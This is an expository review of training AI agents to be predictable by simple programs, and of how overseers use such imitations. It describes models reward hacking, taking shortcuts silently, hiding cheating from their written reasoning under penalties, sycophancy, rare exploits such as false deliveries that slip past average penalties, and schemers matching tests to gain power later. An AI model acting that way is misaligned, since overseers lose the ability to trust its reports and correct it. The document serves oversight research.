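The rule misled the auditor. A gain of −0.29 from 78.5% implies that the auditor's accuracy fell to about 72% once it read the rule, so its ability to predict without the rule doesn't fully explain the result. Pres and colleagues suggest that the model may have satisfied its rules on the training requests without learning to follow them on new ones. The Llama jury and the Gemini auditor may also have interpreted the same vague words differently.

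### A predictable policy and a good one

Pres and colleagues use a deliberately silly rule to show that a predictable model can still behave badly. Their model refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb", so it would refuse to discuss bath bombs but would explain how to make nerve gas. An overseer who knew the rule could predict every refusal and would see both faults immediately. The model's Δ would be zero, and only the task reward J could penalise the policy.

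The improvement on HarmBench therefore depended on the content of Llama's stated rules. Earlier training had taught the model to state respectable principles, and behaviour training brought its actions closer to them. A model that stated a bad rule would presumably learn to follow that rule more reliably. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the general case for such training, cites Africa and Mani's finding that training for consistency can amplify sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users to please them.

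A model can also be consistent in useless ways, such as by saying it will refuse everything and then doing so. Pres and colleagues prevented this by rewarding the model for engaging with requests unless its rule called for refusal, and by continuing its ordinary training in following instructions. In early attempts, models also tended to state the principle "be safe" for every category. A model might follow that principle as it understands safety, but an overseer couldn't use it to predict when the model would do something unsafe. Asking for specific criteria in each category helped.

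The choice of test cases matters as much here as it did for decision trees. When Pres and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, the model complied with almost every training request. With so few refusals in training, a vague rule scored about as well as a precise one, and the auditor's predictions improved much less than in the original experiment. Similarly, behaviour too rare to appear in training can't affect the rule, so a model could state a rule that is accurate for ordinary requests but break it on the very rare request that matters most.

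Behaviour training may also discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words. Pres and colleagues found little sign of this, but their task was refusing requests, and good rules for that are fairly easy to state. A game of Go or a complicated negotiation would be a harder test.

### Keeping the explanation current

An agent's stated rule can go out of date as soon as further training changes the agent. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that a model's explanations can sometimes stay accurate as the model changes, without new training examples. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions such as "if the hint were removed, how would your answer change?", using answers that were correct for the original model. A KL penalty kept its other behaviour close to the original, but some of it still changed.

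The trained model's explanations matched its own new behaviour better than the old behaviour it had learned to describe. Where the two differed, the explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for moral judgements of users, and 63% for refusals. Without the KL penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better. When Guo and colleagues copied internal activations from one run of the model into another, changes that shifted the answer usually shifted the explanation in the same direction (a correlation of 0.89). The model seems to have learned to use some of the same computation for both. If this holds more widely, developers could train an agent once to explain itself, then keep making moderate changes to its behaviour.

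### Reasoning that predicts other answers

A model can also explain a single answer instead of stating a general rule that covers many cases. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts reward a model's reasoning before an answer if that reasoning helps a second model, the simulator, predict how the first would answer a changed version of the question.

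Most of the experiments add a cue to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer. The simulator reads the model's reasoning and answer, then predicts what the model would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the original version of the model rewrites the reasoning to acknowledge the cue's influence, trying up to ten times until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes reasoning that helped the simulator more likely and reasoning that misled it less likely. Adding the rewriting step made training about five times faster than reinforcement learning alone.

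In one example, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat the last donut after her husband had said he wanted it for breakfast. The prompt adds that the user thinks the answer is no. Before training, the model answered no because the matter was minor, and didn't mention the user's opinion. After training, it reasoned that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no. The model was as sycophantic as before, but its reasoning now showed the sycophancy. Hase and Potts intended this, since their reward does not favour any particular kind of evidence for the model to follow.

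With cues, the simulator's score rose by about 35 points. The score combines the share of influenced answers the simulator flags with the share of uninfluenced ones it correctly does not flag. On one dataset of logical inferences, the share of influenced answers it flagged rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement carried over to new cues and new sets of questions, usually with a drop of one or two points in task accuracy.

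For more general changes, such as asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four main datasets, a simulator that saw only the model's original answer also improved, so the gain came from more consistent answers rather than from the reasoning. An imitability reward is meant to produce this consistency, although here the effect was small and accidental.

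Another experiment suggests why general changes are so much harder. Hase and Potts put the cue in the changed question instead of the original, so the model had to describe in advance how it would respond to a cue it hadn't seen. It learned to mention cues, but it had to guess which one would appear, and a wrong guess didn't help the simulator. With general changes, the model similarly can't predict which features of the question will change, so it can't tell what its reasoning needs to explain. Training on cues also didn't improve results on general changes, or vice versa.

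The method failed even on a small variation of the cues. Dissuading cues count against an answer, for example a fake programmer's comment that marks an option as incorrect. They changed the model's answers nearly as often as persuading cues did, 18% of the time compared with 22%. But training raised the simulator's score only from 53% to 57% on dissuading cues, compared with 34% to 72% on persuading cues. The model learned its training examples of dissuading cues perfectly but didn't generalize. Hase and Potts suspect that language models handle negation badly.

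### When explanations mislead the simulator

Cues make convenient tests because the experimenter knows which part of the prompt matters. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, instead studied unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When an investigating model renamed the two inputs a and b, Gemma made the error once in 30 attempts. The names max and min had apparently led it to describe a range that the arithmetic didn't produce.

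Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such investigations and trained two Qwen models to write explanations like the investigator's. Five simulators of different ability then predicted whether particular edits to a prompt would change the behaviour. Explanations from the untrained models didn't help any of them. Explanations from the trained models helped the weaker simulators but made the stronger ones less accurate than they were with the conversation alone. The trained models wrote confident, specific claims that were often wrong, and the stronger simulators already predicted well enough without them that the wrong claims lowered their accuracy.

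This isn't a direct test of Self-CTRL or of Hase and Potts's method, because the models learned to imitate written explanations and weren't rewarded when a simulator succeeded. But it does give a reason to worry that if a developer rewards explanations that help a weak simulator, the reward could rise while a more capable overseer becomes less accurate. Neither method has a counterpart to the sneaky prover in prover-verifier games, so the simulator gets no practice at rejecting false explanations.

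Karvonen and colleagues had more success with a narrower task, training the same models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour. This ability carried over to new kinds of conversation, and the models became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversation. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour equally well, so the models had apparently learned facts about their behaviour that an outsider could also learn, without drawing on private knowledge of themselves. By contrast, Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations helped predict behaviour for every model they tested, and that models benefited from knowledge that outsiders lacked. Karvonen and colleagues think the tasks may explain the difference, since Mayne and colleagues studied classifications of data in tables, where the possible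 reasons are few and easy to name.

### Simulators that don't need the explanation

A simulator can also predict well for reasons that have nothing to do with the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché and colleagues had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as ones that sort film reviews by opinion or biographies by profession. They chose test cases so that the classifier was right on half of them, so a simulator that always gave the correct answer would match the classifier 50% of the time.

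On several datasets, simulators matched the classifier more than 70% of the time without seeing any explanation or any example of its outputs. They must have agreed with at least 40% of its mistakes, presumably because the same texts mislead both. Adding explanations changed most predictions very little. For one set of biographies, two explanation methods had the same average score, 71.2%, although one described the concept behind "dentist" with words like "dentistry" and "teeth" and the other's description began with "scholarship" and "professor". Telling the simulators to imitate the classifier generally made them worse.

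Poché and colleagues showed that hiding the names of the classes, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class 0", stops the simulator from answering from general knowledge but creates another shortcut. They invented an explanation that only reveals which profession belongs to which number. It beat every real method, even though it describes nothing about how the classifier works. They recommend including an empty explanation of this kind in every such test, along with several simulators and extra cases in which the model makes mistakes.

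Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so larger ones might use explanations more. Karvonen and colleagues' strong simulators evidently used them, since wrong explanations made their predictions worse.

These shortcuts matter more in training than in testing. If an agent earns reward whenever a simulator predicts it correctly, it can collect much of that reward by doing what the simulator would have guessed anyway, even if its stated rule is uninformative. Developers can instead reward only what the explanation adds to the simulator's unaided guess, but that gives the agent a reason to act in ways the simulator wouldn't guess, because an explanation can't correct a guess that was already right. Hase and Potts encountered a version of this problem when they gave extra weight to reasoning that turned a wrong prediction into a right one, which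 mostly happened when a cue had changed the model's answer. When they set the weight too high, the model could start to follow cues more often.

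## Does a simple imitation help the overseer?

The argument for rewarding imitability has four premises:

1. An overseer can predict an agent from a simple imitation of it.
2. Predicting the agent helps the overseer catch its mistakes.
3. Training for imitability gives more of this help than extracting a program after ordinary training.
4. The help is worth the performance that the agent loses.

Researchers have shown that people can follow small programs, but the argument for the reward also requires that these programs help overseers catch the agent's mistakes and that the reward lead to better programs than those extracted from ordinary agents. A perfectly predictable agent would be little safer if overseers still missed its mistakes, and developers would have no reason to use the reward if ordinary agents yielded equally good programs. Results on catching mistakes are mixed, and there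 is very little evidence on whether the reward improves on extraction.

### Measuring readability without readers

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) uses measurements that a computer can make. Two of these are based on Lipton's distinction between the work needed for one prediction and the size of the whole model. The time a program takes to choose an action stands in for the effort of working out that action by hand, and the program's size in bytes stands in for the effort of reading all of it.

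One study distilled trained networks into about 40,000 small policies for 16 control tasks and games. The policies were linear formulas, decision trees, or tiny neural networks.

These measurements mean little until all the policies are in one language. A linear policy for mountain car can appear in code as a single command, "policy.predict(s)", which leaves the arithmetic to a software library. A tree or a network can appear as the same command. When Kohler and colleagues measured policies in this form, those of the same type got almost the same score however many parameters they had. They therefore rewrote every policy as plain Python that does one operation at a time. The mountain car policy became three sums:

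```
left  =  0.969 · position − 30.830 · velocity + 0.575
coast = −0.205 · position + 22.592 · velocity − 0.63
right = −0.763 · position +  8.237 · velocity + 0.054
```

The agent takes the action with the largest sum. Near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, it pushes left if the car is already rolling left faster than about 0.009, and otherwise pushes right until the car is close to top speed. A reader needs some algebra to work this out.

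Trees were simpler than neural networks when measured by running time, which matches earlier studies with people. Networks could be simpler than trees with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. Kohler and colleagues count both results in favour of their method, because Lipton had argued that a compact network can be easier to read than a deep tree. This is a weak test, since either ranking would have agreed with some earlier work. Running time is also a flawed measure of human effort. A processor can multiply by 30.830 about as quickly as it compares two numbers, but a person can't, so running time probably understates how much easier a tree is for a person to follow than a formula.

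The trade-off between simplicity and performance varied by task. In lunar landing, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward, and a small network gave the best compromise. In Pong, a tree gave the best compromise, and only fairly simple policies solved the game. This may have more to do with how well each type of policy learns from a teacher than with any benefit of simplicity. In Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 features in each state, none of the small policies reached the target score. The number of features was the best predictor of how complex a good policy had to be.

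### Pruning extracted trees

Extracted trees are often larger than necessary because the fitting algorithm keeps adding branches until it reaches its limit. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, prune these trees after fitting. Their most successful method runs the tree, counts how often it visits each node, and deletes a batch of the least visited ones. It then runs the smaller tree and keeps the change only if the return stays above a minimum. Otherwise, it splits the batch in half and tries deleting each half separately, which isolates the branches that matter to the return.

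For cart-pole, this left a tree with six endpoints that performed as well as before. In a version of lunar landing with continuous controls, a tree with 1,024 endpoints achieved 90% of the network's return, one with 126 achieved 62%, and one with 32 achieved 78%. Returns varied so much between episodes that the 126-endpoint tree's lower result than the 32-endpoint tree's could be partly chance. On harder tasks, much of the loss came before any pruning. A simulated two-legged walker's return was 3,917 with the network and 1,815 with the extracted tree.

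Ringer and Tokic accept a cut if the return holds up, even if the smaller tree no longer agrees with the network. A pruned tree may therefore work well as a policy but describe the original agent poorly. Deleting rarely visited branches also removes the tree's description of how the agent acts in unusual situations, unless the deletion affects the average return enough for the cut to be rejected.

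*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) shows that one imitation can match an agent's actions more often than another and still earn much less return. For one lunar landing agent, a decision tree matched the agent's action in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return. A set of weighted sums matched it in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of its return. The tree is therefore the better choice for predicting the agent's actions, even though it is worse at landing the spacecraft.

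### Can people use the imitation to predict the agent?

Qian and colleagues also gave 50 people a decision tree for the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man and asked them to work out its action in four situations. An answer was correct if it matched the tree, so the study tested whether people can follow the tree, not whether they can predict the network. The tree branches on unnamed numbers that another network computes from the screen, so a participant could get every answer right without knowing where the ghosts were. The trees in the paper are also cut to a depth of three to make them readable, but the fidelity and return figures come from the full trees.

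There is better evidence that people can predict an agent's actions from an explanation in words. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, participants watched part of an agent's route, guessed its next action, read an explanation and guessed again. The odds of a correct guess were 4 to 18 times as high with the paper's explanations as with no explanation or with two simpler kinds. The paper found no significant difference between its explanations and ones by human experts.

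Language models' explanations of their own answers have helped people much less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a related question, and asked how GPT-4 would answer the second question. Participants were right 61.4% of the time without GPT-4's explanation and 63.4% with it. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Some switched from a correct guess to a wrong one because of a plausible detail in the explanation.

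Participants did best when an explanation stated a criterion that also answered the related question. This favours imitable agents, since a short program is a list of such criteria and covers every case, while GPT-4 was explaining one answer at a time. But the rise in participants' confidence suggests that asking people how well they understand an agent may be a poor way to judge an explanation.

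### Predicting a model and noticing its errors

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) separates simulatability from verifiability, which concerns whether an explanation helps people judge if a given answer is correct.

The largest experiments on this difference are by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They recruited 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some participants had a model with two features and others had one with eight. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The two-feature formula was

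price = $350,000 · bathrooms + $1,000 · square feet − $260,000

Everyone saw the same apartments and, after rounding, almost always the same predictions, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model. In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its advice no more closely than people given the hidden eight-feature model, even though following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

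The error-detection test used apartments with too many bathrooms. For an invented 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the formula gives $1,516,000. This is far too high because the formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The table shows how well people who saw a formula corrected this prediction, compared with people who didn't.

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Correction by people who saw a formula |
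|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Smaller |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the US average | Smaller |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | About the same |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Smaller without the warning, about the same with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. In the first two experiments, predicting the model well may have added to the problem. People who saw the formula had already written down a high price as their guess of its output, which could have pulled their own estimate upwards. People who didn't see it tended to assume the model would allow for the extra bathrooms, so they started from a lower number. The fourth experiment left out the guessing step, and people who saw the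 formula still did worse when there was no warning, so anchoring on the guess can't be the whole explanation.

These results concern laypeople, one simple kind of model and a few unusual apartments. The problem was also easy to remedy by warning people or first asking them for their own estimate. The readable model also helped the researchers, who could tell which apartments it would get wrong because they could see its large weight on bathrooms. They say that finding such cases would have been harder with a black box. A short program may therefore help an auditor looking for weaknesses before deployment more than an operator who has to approve individual decisions.

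But auditors also have trouble judging formal rules. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether sets of formal rules would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag. Participants were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve the rules, which made them better at recognizing adequate sets than inadequate ones.

Newer studies of people who receive advice from AI have found similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with help from an AI that assessed both photographs and specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed. When participants could see that the assessments agreed, they followed the advice more, including when it was wrong. Seeing a disagreement didn't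 change their decisions. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians whose diagnoses became 9.1 percentage points less accurate when a biased AI gave them advice and explanations. The explanations didn't help them recognize the bias.

When an agent has been trained to be easy for simple programs to imitate, a program's agreement with it is almost no evidence that the agent's action is right, because the training produced the agreement. An overseer who sees the two recommend the same action may still mistake this for a second opinion in the action's favour.

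### Is the reward better than extraction, and what does it cost?

Wu and colleagues found that tree-regularized networks were more accurate than conventionally regularized ones at equal path length. This is close to the comparison needed for the argument, since they fitted a tree to every network after training, but their networks make predictions and don't act. PROPEL, which brings the program into training, does produce agents, and it outperformed earlier ways of learning programs. But it deploys the program itself, so its results can't show whether a program describes a network any better.

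No study has directly compared agents that keep their networks when trained with and without the penalty. Kohler and colleagues, Ringer and Tokic, and Qian and colleagues all started from networks trained only for return. A proper test would train the same kind of agent both ways, extract a program of the same size from each, and measure how well people predict each agent's behavior and catch its mistakes.

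Results on the half-cheetah suggest where such a test might find a difference. Bastani and colleagues' tree scored only about 4% below its network's return of 4,189. Ringer and Tokic's smaller tree scored 5,023, which was 44% below its network's 8,898. The two teams may have used different versions of the simulator. Still, it seems that as networks improve, their imitations can improve too but fall further behind. A penalty during training would act on this gap, but might close it mainly by making the agent worse.

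The reward could therefore take away anything from none to most of the agent's skill. A moderate tree penalty did not reduce the sepsis networks' accuracy, while training a prover to be legible removed half of what it had gained from training for correctness. In the most extreme case, one of the Ms. Pac-Man agents in *ReShap* took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so a tree with no questions imitates it perfectly. Whether a smaller loss is acceptable depends on how many more mistakes overseers would catch, and nobody has measured that for an agent trained to be imitable.

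### Automated checkers

The strongest reply to these doubts is that the overseer can be software. A formula won't distract it from an odd apartment, and it can process programs far too large for people to read.

A decision tree is simple to check because each endpoint's region has only a lower and an upper limit on each feature. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a lander near the ground ever fires an engine that pushes it down. The checker tests whether the region of any endpoint that chooses this action overlaps the states near the ground. With 1,024 endpoints and eight features, this takes at most about 8,000 range comparisons, which a computer finishes almost instantly.

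Kohler and colleagues used a verification program for neural networks to check 500 random questions of this kind about each task. The time it needed rose steeply with network size, even though the largest network had only two layers of 16 units. They didn't time the same questions on trees because trees need different software, which would have made the comparison unfair.

Language models may also make better use of explanations than people do. In the study by Hong and Roth, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker model's predictions by about 30 percentage points, a stronger model's by about 15, and people's by two, although the models judged a wider set of questions. A model's guesses matched people's only about 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, so the models weren't good substitutes for human readers, but that matters little if the overseer is a model.

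Someone still has to decide what to check. Kohler and colleagues say that writing questions to cover every risk is an open problem, and the participants who misjudged the rules for capture the flag show how easily people approve a bad specification. A proof about the tree holds for the network only where the two agree, and finding every disagreement requires analysing the network, the slow step the tree was meant to avoid.

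Automated checking also weakens the case for the reward in one respect. If the overseer can check a tree with thousands of endpoints, developers can allow much larger programs, which can match an ordinary agent more closely. Bastani and colleagues' half-cheetah tree, which is far too large for a person to read, came from a network that was not trained to be easy to imitate.

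## Does the reward simplify the agent or only the measurement?

The case for the reward assumes that a good imitability score describes the agent accurately. The opposing argument is that training can improve the score and leave the agent as complicated as before. It has four premises:

1. The score covers only the states that developers test and only the outputs that they compare.
2. An agent can match a simple program there and behave in complicated ways elsewhere.
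3. Training produces such agents when the complicated behaviour earns enough reward.
4. Overseers trust the score, so they look less closely at an agent that scores well.

If all four hold, overseers may be worse off than with no score, because they stop looking for behaviour that is still there.

The first two premises follow from the formula. The trading agent that held its shares for 250 days had a simple record regardless of what it was computing, even though nobody had trained it to look simple. The fourth premise is plausible, since people who saw a simple formula for apartment prices often corrected its worst errors less than people who didn't see it. The third premise is harder to judge and depends on how training weighs rare behaviour.

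### Rare departures under an average penalty

Suppose an agent follows its best program except in a share d of the tested states, where its output is at distance D from the program's. Let g be the return that these departures add, divided by d. Policy B's departures, for example, added 1 to its return and covered 20% of states, so its g was 5. The departures change the agent's score by

d·g − λ·d·D = d · (g − λ·D)

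Because d multiplies the whole expression, it can't change the sign. The score rises whenever g is greater than λ·D, whether the agent departs from the program in a fifth of all states or one in 10,000. For B, D was 1, so the threshold was λ = 5, as before.

If the agent departs from the program in one state in 10,000, at a distance of 2, this adds only 0.0002 to Δ. A developer who saw that figure would probably conclude the program describes the agent almost perfectly.

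Imagine a warehouse robot whose program is to carry each parcel to its shelf and scan it. The robot can get more reward than the program in two ways. In 5% of states, it can save a little time by taking a shorter route. In one state in 10,000, the scanner is down, and the robot can register a whole batch of parcels as delivered without moving them. The table shows the effect of a penalty when λ is 8 and both departures from the program are at a distance of 2.

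| Departure | Share of states (d) | g | Gain (d·g) | Penalty (λ·d·D) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter route | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.8 | Training removes it |
| False deliveries | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.0016 | Training keeps it |

The penalty removes the departures that add the least reward and leaves those that add the most, so the average distance falls from 0.1002 to 0.0002 but the false deliveries continue. To stop them, the developer would have to raise λ above 500, and the robot would then also give up every useful exception with a g below 1,000.

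The program class doesn't solve this problem. A program with one more rule could describe either departure and bring that departure's distance to zero, but covering the shorter route would lower Δ 500 times as much, so the best imitator would use the rule for the shorter route. Measuring distance by KL divergence helps only a little. If the agent always takes a particular action and the program gives that action a probability of one in a million, D is about 13.8, which raises the threshold for g from 16 to about 110.

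Rarity offers some protection, because training can only reinforce what the agent has tried. A state that occurs once in 10,000 steps comes up about 100 times in a million, and the robot has to try a false delivery on at least one of those occasions for training to reinforce it. Rarity is less reassuring for a language model, which may already know the trick from its earlier training.

States outside the tested set carry no penalty, so any gain in reward there is enough to favor behavior that simple programs can't easily imitate. If the agent never meets a state in training, neither the reward nor the penalty directly shapes what it will do there.

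*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a related result for the KL penalty that keeps a language model close to a reference model. It assumes that the reward comes from an imperfect scoring model. If the scoring model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not extremely rare, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence, and still be no more useful than the reference model.

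The proof relies on the cost of making a rare response more common. Raising its probability from q to a much larger α costs a divergence of roughly

α · log(α / q)

Suppose the reference model produces a response with a reward of at least x with probability 1/x². For x = 1,000, this probability is one in a million. A policy that gives such a response once in 100 times gains about 10 in average reward and diverges from the reference model by about 0.09. For x = 1,000,000, the policy gains the same 10 by giving such a response only once in 100,000 times, and the divergence falls to about 0.00016. So the more extreme the error, the less the policy has to depart from the reference model for the same gain.

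This doesn't work when errors are light-tailed. If the probability of a reward above x shrinks like e⁻ˣ, raising the average reward by 10 through occasional responses with a reward of 1,000 requires a divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, the best policy can be made as useful as one likes by weakening the KL penalty enough.

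Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and both looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models would overrate. Using the best text from that search in 1% of outputs would produce a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The theorem therefore doesn't seem to describe those models. However, Kwa and colleagues expect that future rewards could have heavier tails, and they doubt that errors are independent of usefulness. They point out that developers can prevent the extreme case by capping the reward. In the warehouse, a cap would limit what the robot could gain from a false delivery.

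Even without extreme errors, a KL penalty may leave an exploit in place. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to score well with a weak judge, using either no penalty or one of four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking, meaning exploitation of flaws in the reward, at every setting. The experiment trained one model against one judge, and the reference was another language model instead of a small program. Still, the result fits the formula if the exploit raised the reward by more than any of these penalties lowered it.

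### Google's accidental penalty

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a case in which training changed the evidence of a behaviour more than the behaviour itself. During a small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms in the reasoning, fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

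If those signs rise in proportion to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The shortcuts that the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to about 80. Someone who counted hacking terms would have seen a large improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end.

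In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning text, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that penalizing the text caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the episode to illustrate why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The effect may differ in other companies' models. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) points out that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

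The case applies most directly to rewards for what a model writes, such as its reasoning or a rule it states about itself. A model can change what it writes about a shortcut and still take the shortcut. A reward for imitable actions compares the actions themselves, so in a tested state the agent can improve its score only by acting more like the program. The agent could still depart from the program undetected in states that developers don't test or in outputs they don't compare. Google's figures don't measure how often that would happen.

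Experiments at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) come closer to the imitability formula, because their penalty, a KL penalty, measured distance from a reference policy. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), trained models on programming problems that they could rarely solve but could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program with a success code before the tests ran. The instructions described the cheats and told the models not to use them, but many models learned to use them. In one pair of runs, the model trained with the KL penalty more often wrote as though it were solving the problem honestly and then cheated. The researchers called this only a hypothesis because they had few runs.

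Three months later, UK AISI reported the same effect in three repeated runs with a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. In a Qwen model, the reasoning failed to match the final code about 70% of the time without the penalty and nearly 100% with it. Applying the penalty only to the final code roughly halved the mismatch in Olmo.

The averaged penalty explains this pattern well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the reward comes at the end of a response and the KL penalty is spread across its tokens. When the model writes about a cheat, its text moves far from the reference model's. If the model can cheat without thinking about it first, this writing adds no reward, so its g is zero and the penalty removes it. The cheating code produces the whole reward, so it stays. The penalty therefore removed the harmless departures, which were also the ones that would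 have alerted a reader to the cheating.

These experiments used three cheats that worked on every problem and were easy to memorize. UK AISI expects that a cheat that takes real thought to find would stay visible in the reasoning. In separate tests of misalignment, models that cheated openly behaved badly about three times as often as models that cheated silently. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports earlier experiments showing that pressure on outputs alone can also make written reasoning less revealing, so a reward for imitable actions might have this side effect too.

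### Simple copies outside familiar data

A simple imitation can mislead overseers even if training never gave the agent a reason to hide anything. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) simplified part of the internal calculations of small transformers and checked whether each simplified copy still behaved like the original.

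In the first experiments, the models learned to close nested brackets. There were 20 types of bracket, so a model had to track the type and depth of each open bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified the numbers that an attention head compares to find the matching bracket. A copy of the model that kept only four dimensions of those numbers made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still nearly perfect, but the copy's predictions often differed from the original's.

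The copies had kept coarse features, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth. These were enough for familiar sequences, but the originals used finer distinctions to handle new ones. Another simplification made the head attend to a single bracket instead of spreading its attention. It matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better on brackets nested more deeply than any in training, so someone who relied on it would have overestimated the original.

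The same thing happened with models trained on Java to predict the next character in computer code. Their simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. In the worst case, predicting a word repeated from earlier in the code, simplifying a single attention head cut agreement to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language. But there was no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

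*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows that a copy of a network can capture a large share of the variation in its internal activity and still lose an entire ability. The network was trained to recognize an easy feature and a hard one, and the copy kept only the directions along which the network's activity varied most. With two directions, the copy still recognized the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four directions to beat chance.

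All of these networks were small, and the researchers simplified their internals instead of fitting programs to their outputs. A decision tree has the same weakness, though, because the algorithm fits it only to the tested states. Training for imitability makes the agent agree with the tree in those states. These experiments can't show whether the agent would also become more like the tree in new states, because none of them trained a network to be easy to simplify.

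Data from the tested states can't settle the question either. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a similar problem with an AI system that guards a diamond and answers questions about whether the diamond is safe. One version of the system reports what it has worked out about the room, while the other reports what a person watching the camera would believe. In training, people ask only about cases they can judge correctly, so both versions give the same answers and have the same loss. They differ only when a thief tampers with the camera in a way nobody notices. If the people labelling the training data make a mistake, training will favour the second version, because it copies the mistake.

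An agent that follows a simple program everywhere can get the same imitability score as one that follows it only where developers test. Rewarding the score doesn't favor either agent, so the outcome depends on which kind of network training tends to produce.

### Simplicity and scheming

Training might favour an agent that follows the program everywhere, because that agent needs only one way of behaving. But some people have argued that a preference for simplicity would favour dishonest agents instead. Carlsmith weighs this argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems will pretend to be well-behaved in training to gain power later. Such an agent, called a schemer, has a strong reason to match the program wherever developers test it.

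The argument starts from the claim that almost any long-term goal could lead an agent to scheme, because doing well in training may help it pursue that goal later. Training could therefore produce a schemer with whichever of these goals is simplest. An honest agent needs a more specific goal, such as following instructions helpfully and honestly, which might be more complicated.

Carlsmith doubts that the difference in simplicity is large enough to matter. He mostly measures simplicity by the number of parameters a network needs for an algorithm, because using fewer leaves more for other things that training rewards. Suppose a network has a trillion parameters, uses 1% of them to represent complex concepts, and knows 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, or a millionth of the network. A schemer with the simplest possible goal would save less than that,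 because it still has to understand honesty in order to imitate it.

The only remaining saving is in the parameters needed to make a concept the agent already has into its goal. If the network has 2⁵⁰ concepts, a 50-digit binary number is enough to pick out any of them. At one parameter per digit, a schemer would save at most 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion of a trillion-parameter network. Carlsmith calls this estimate an intuition pump, and nobody knows whether networks store goals in anything like this way.

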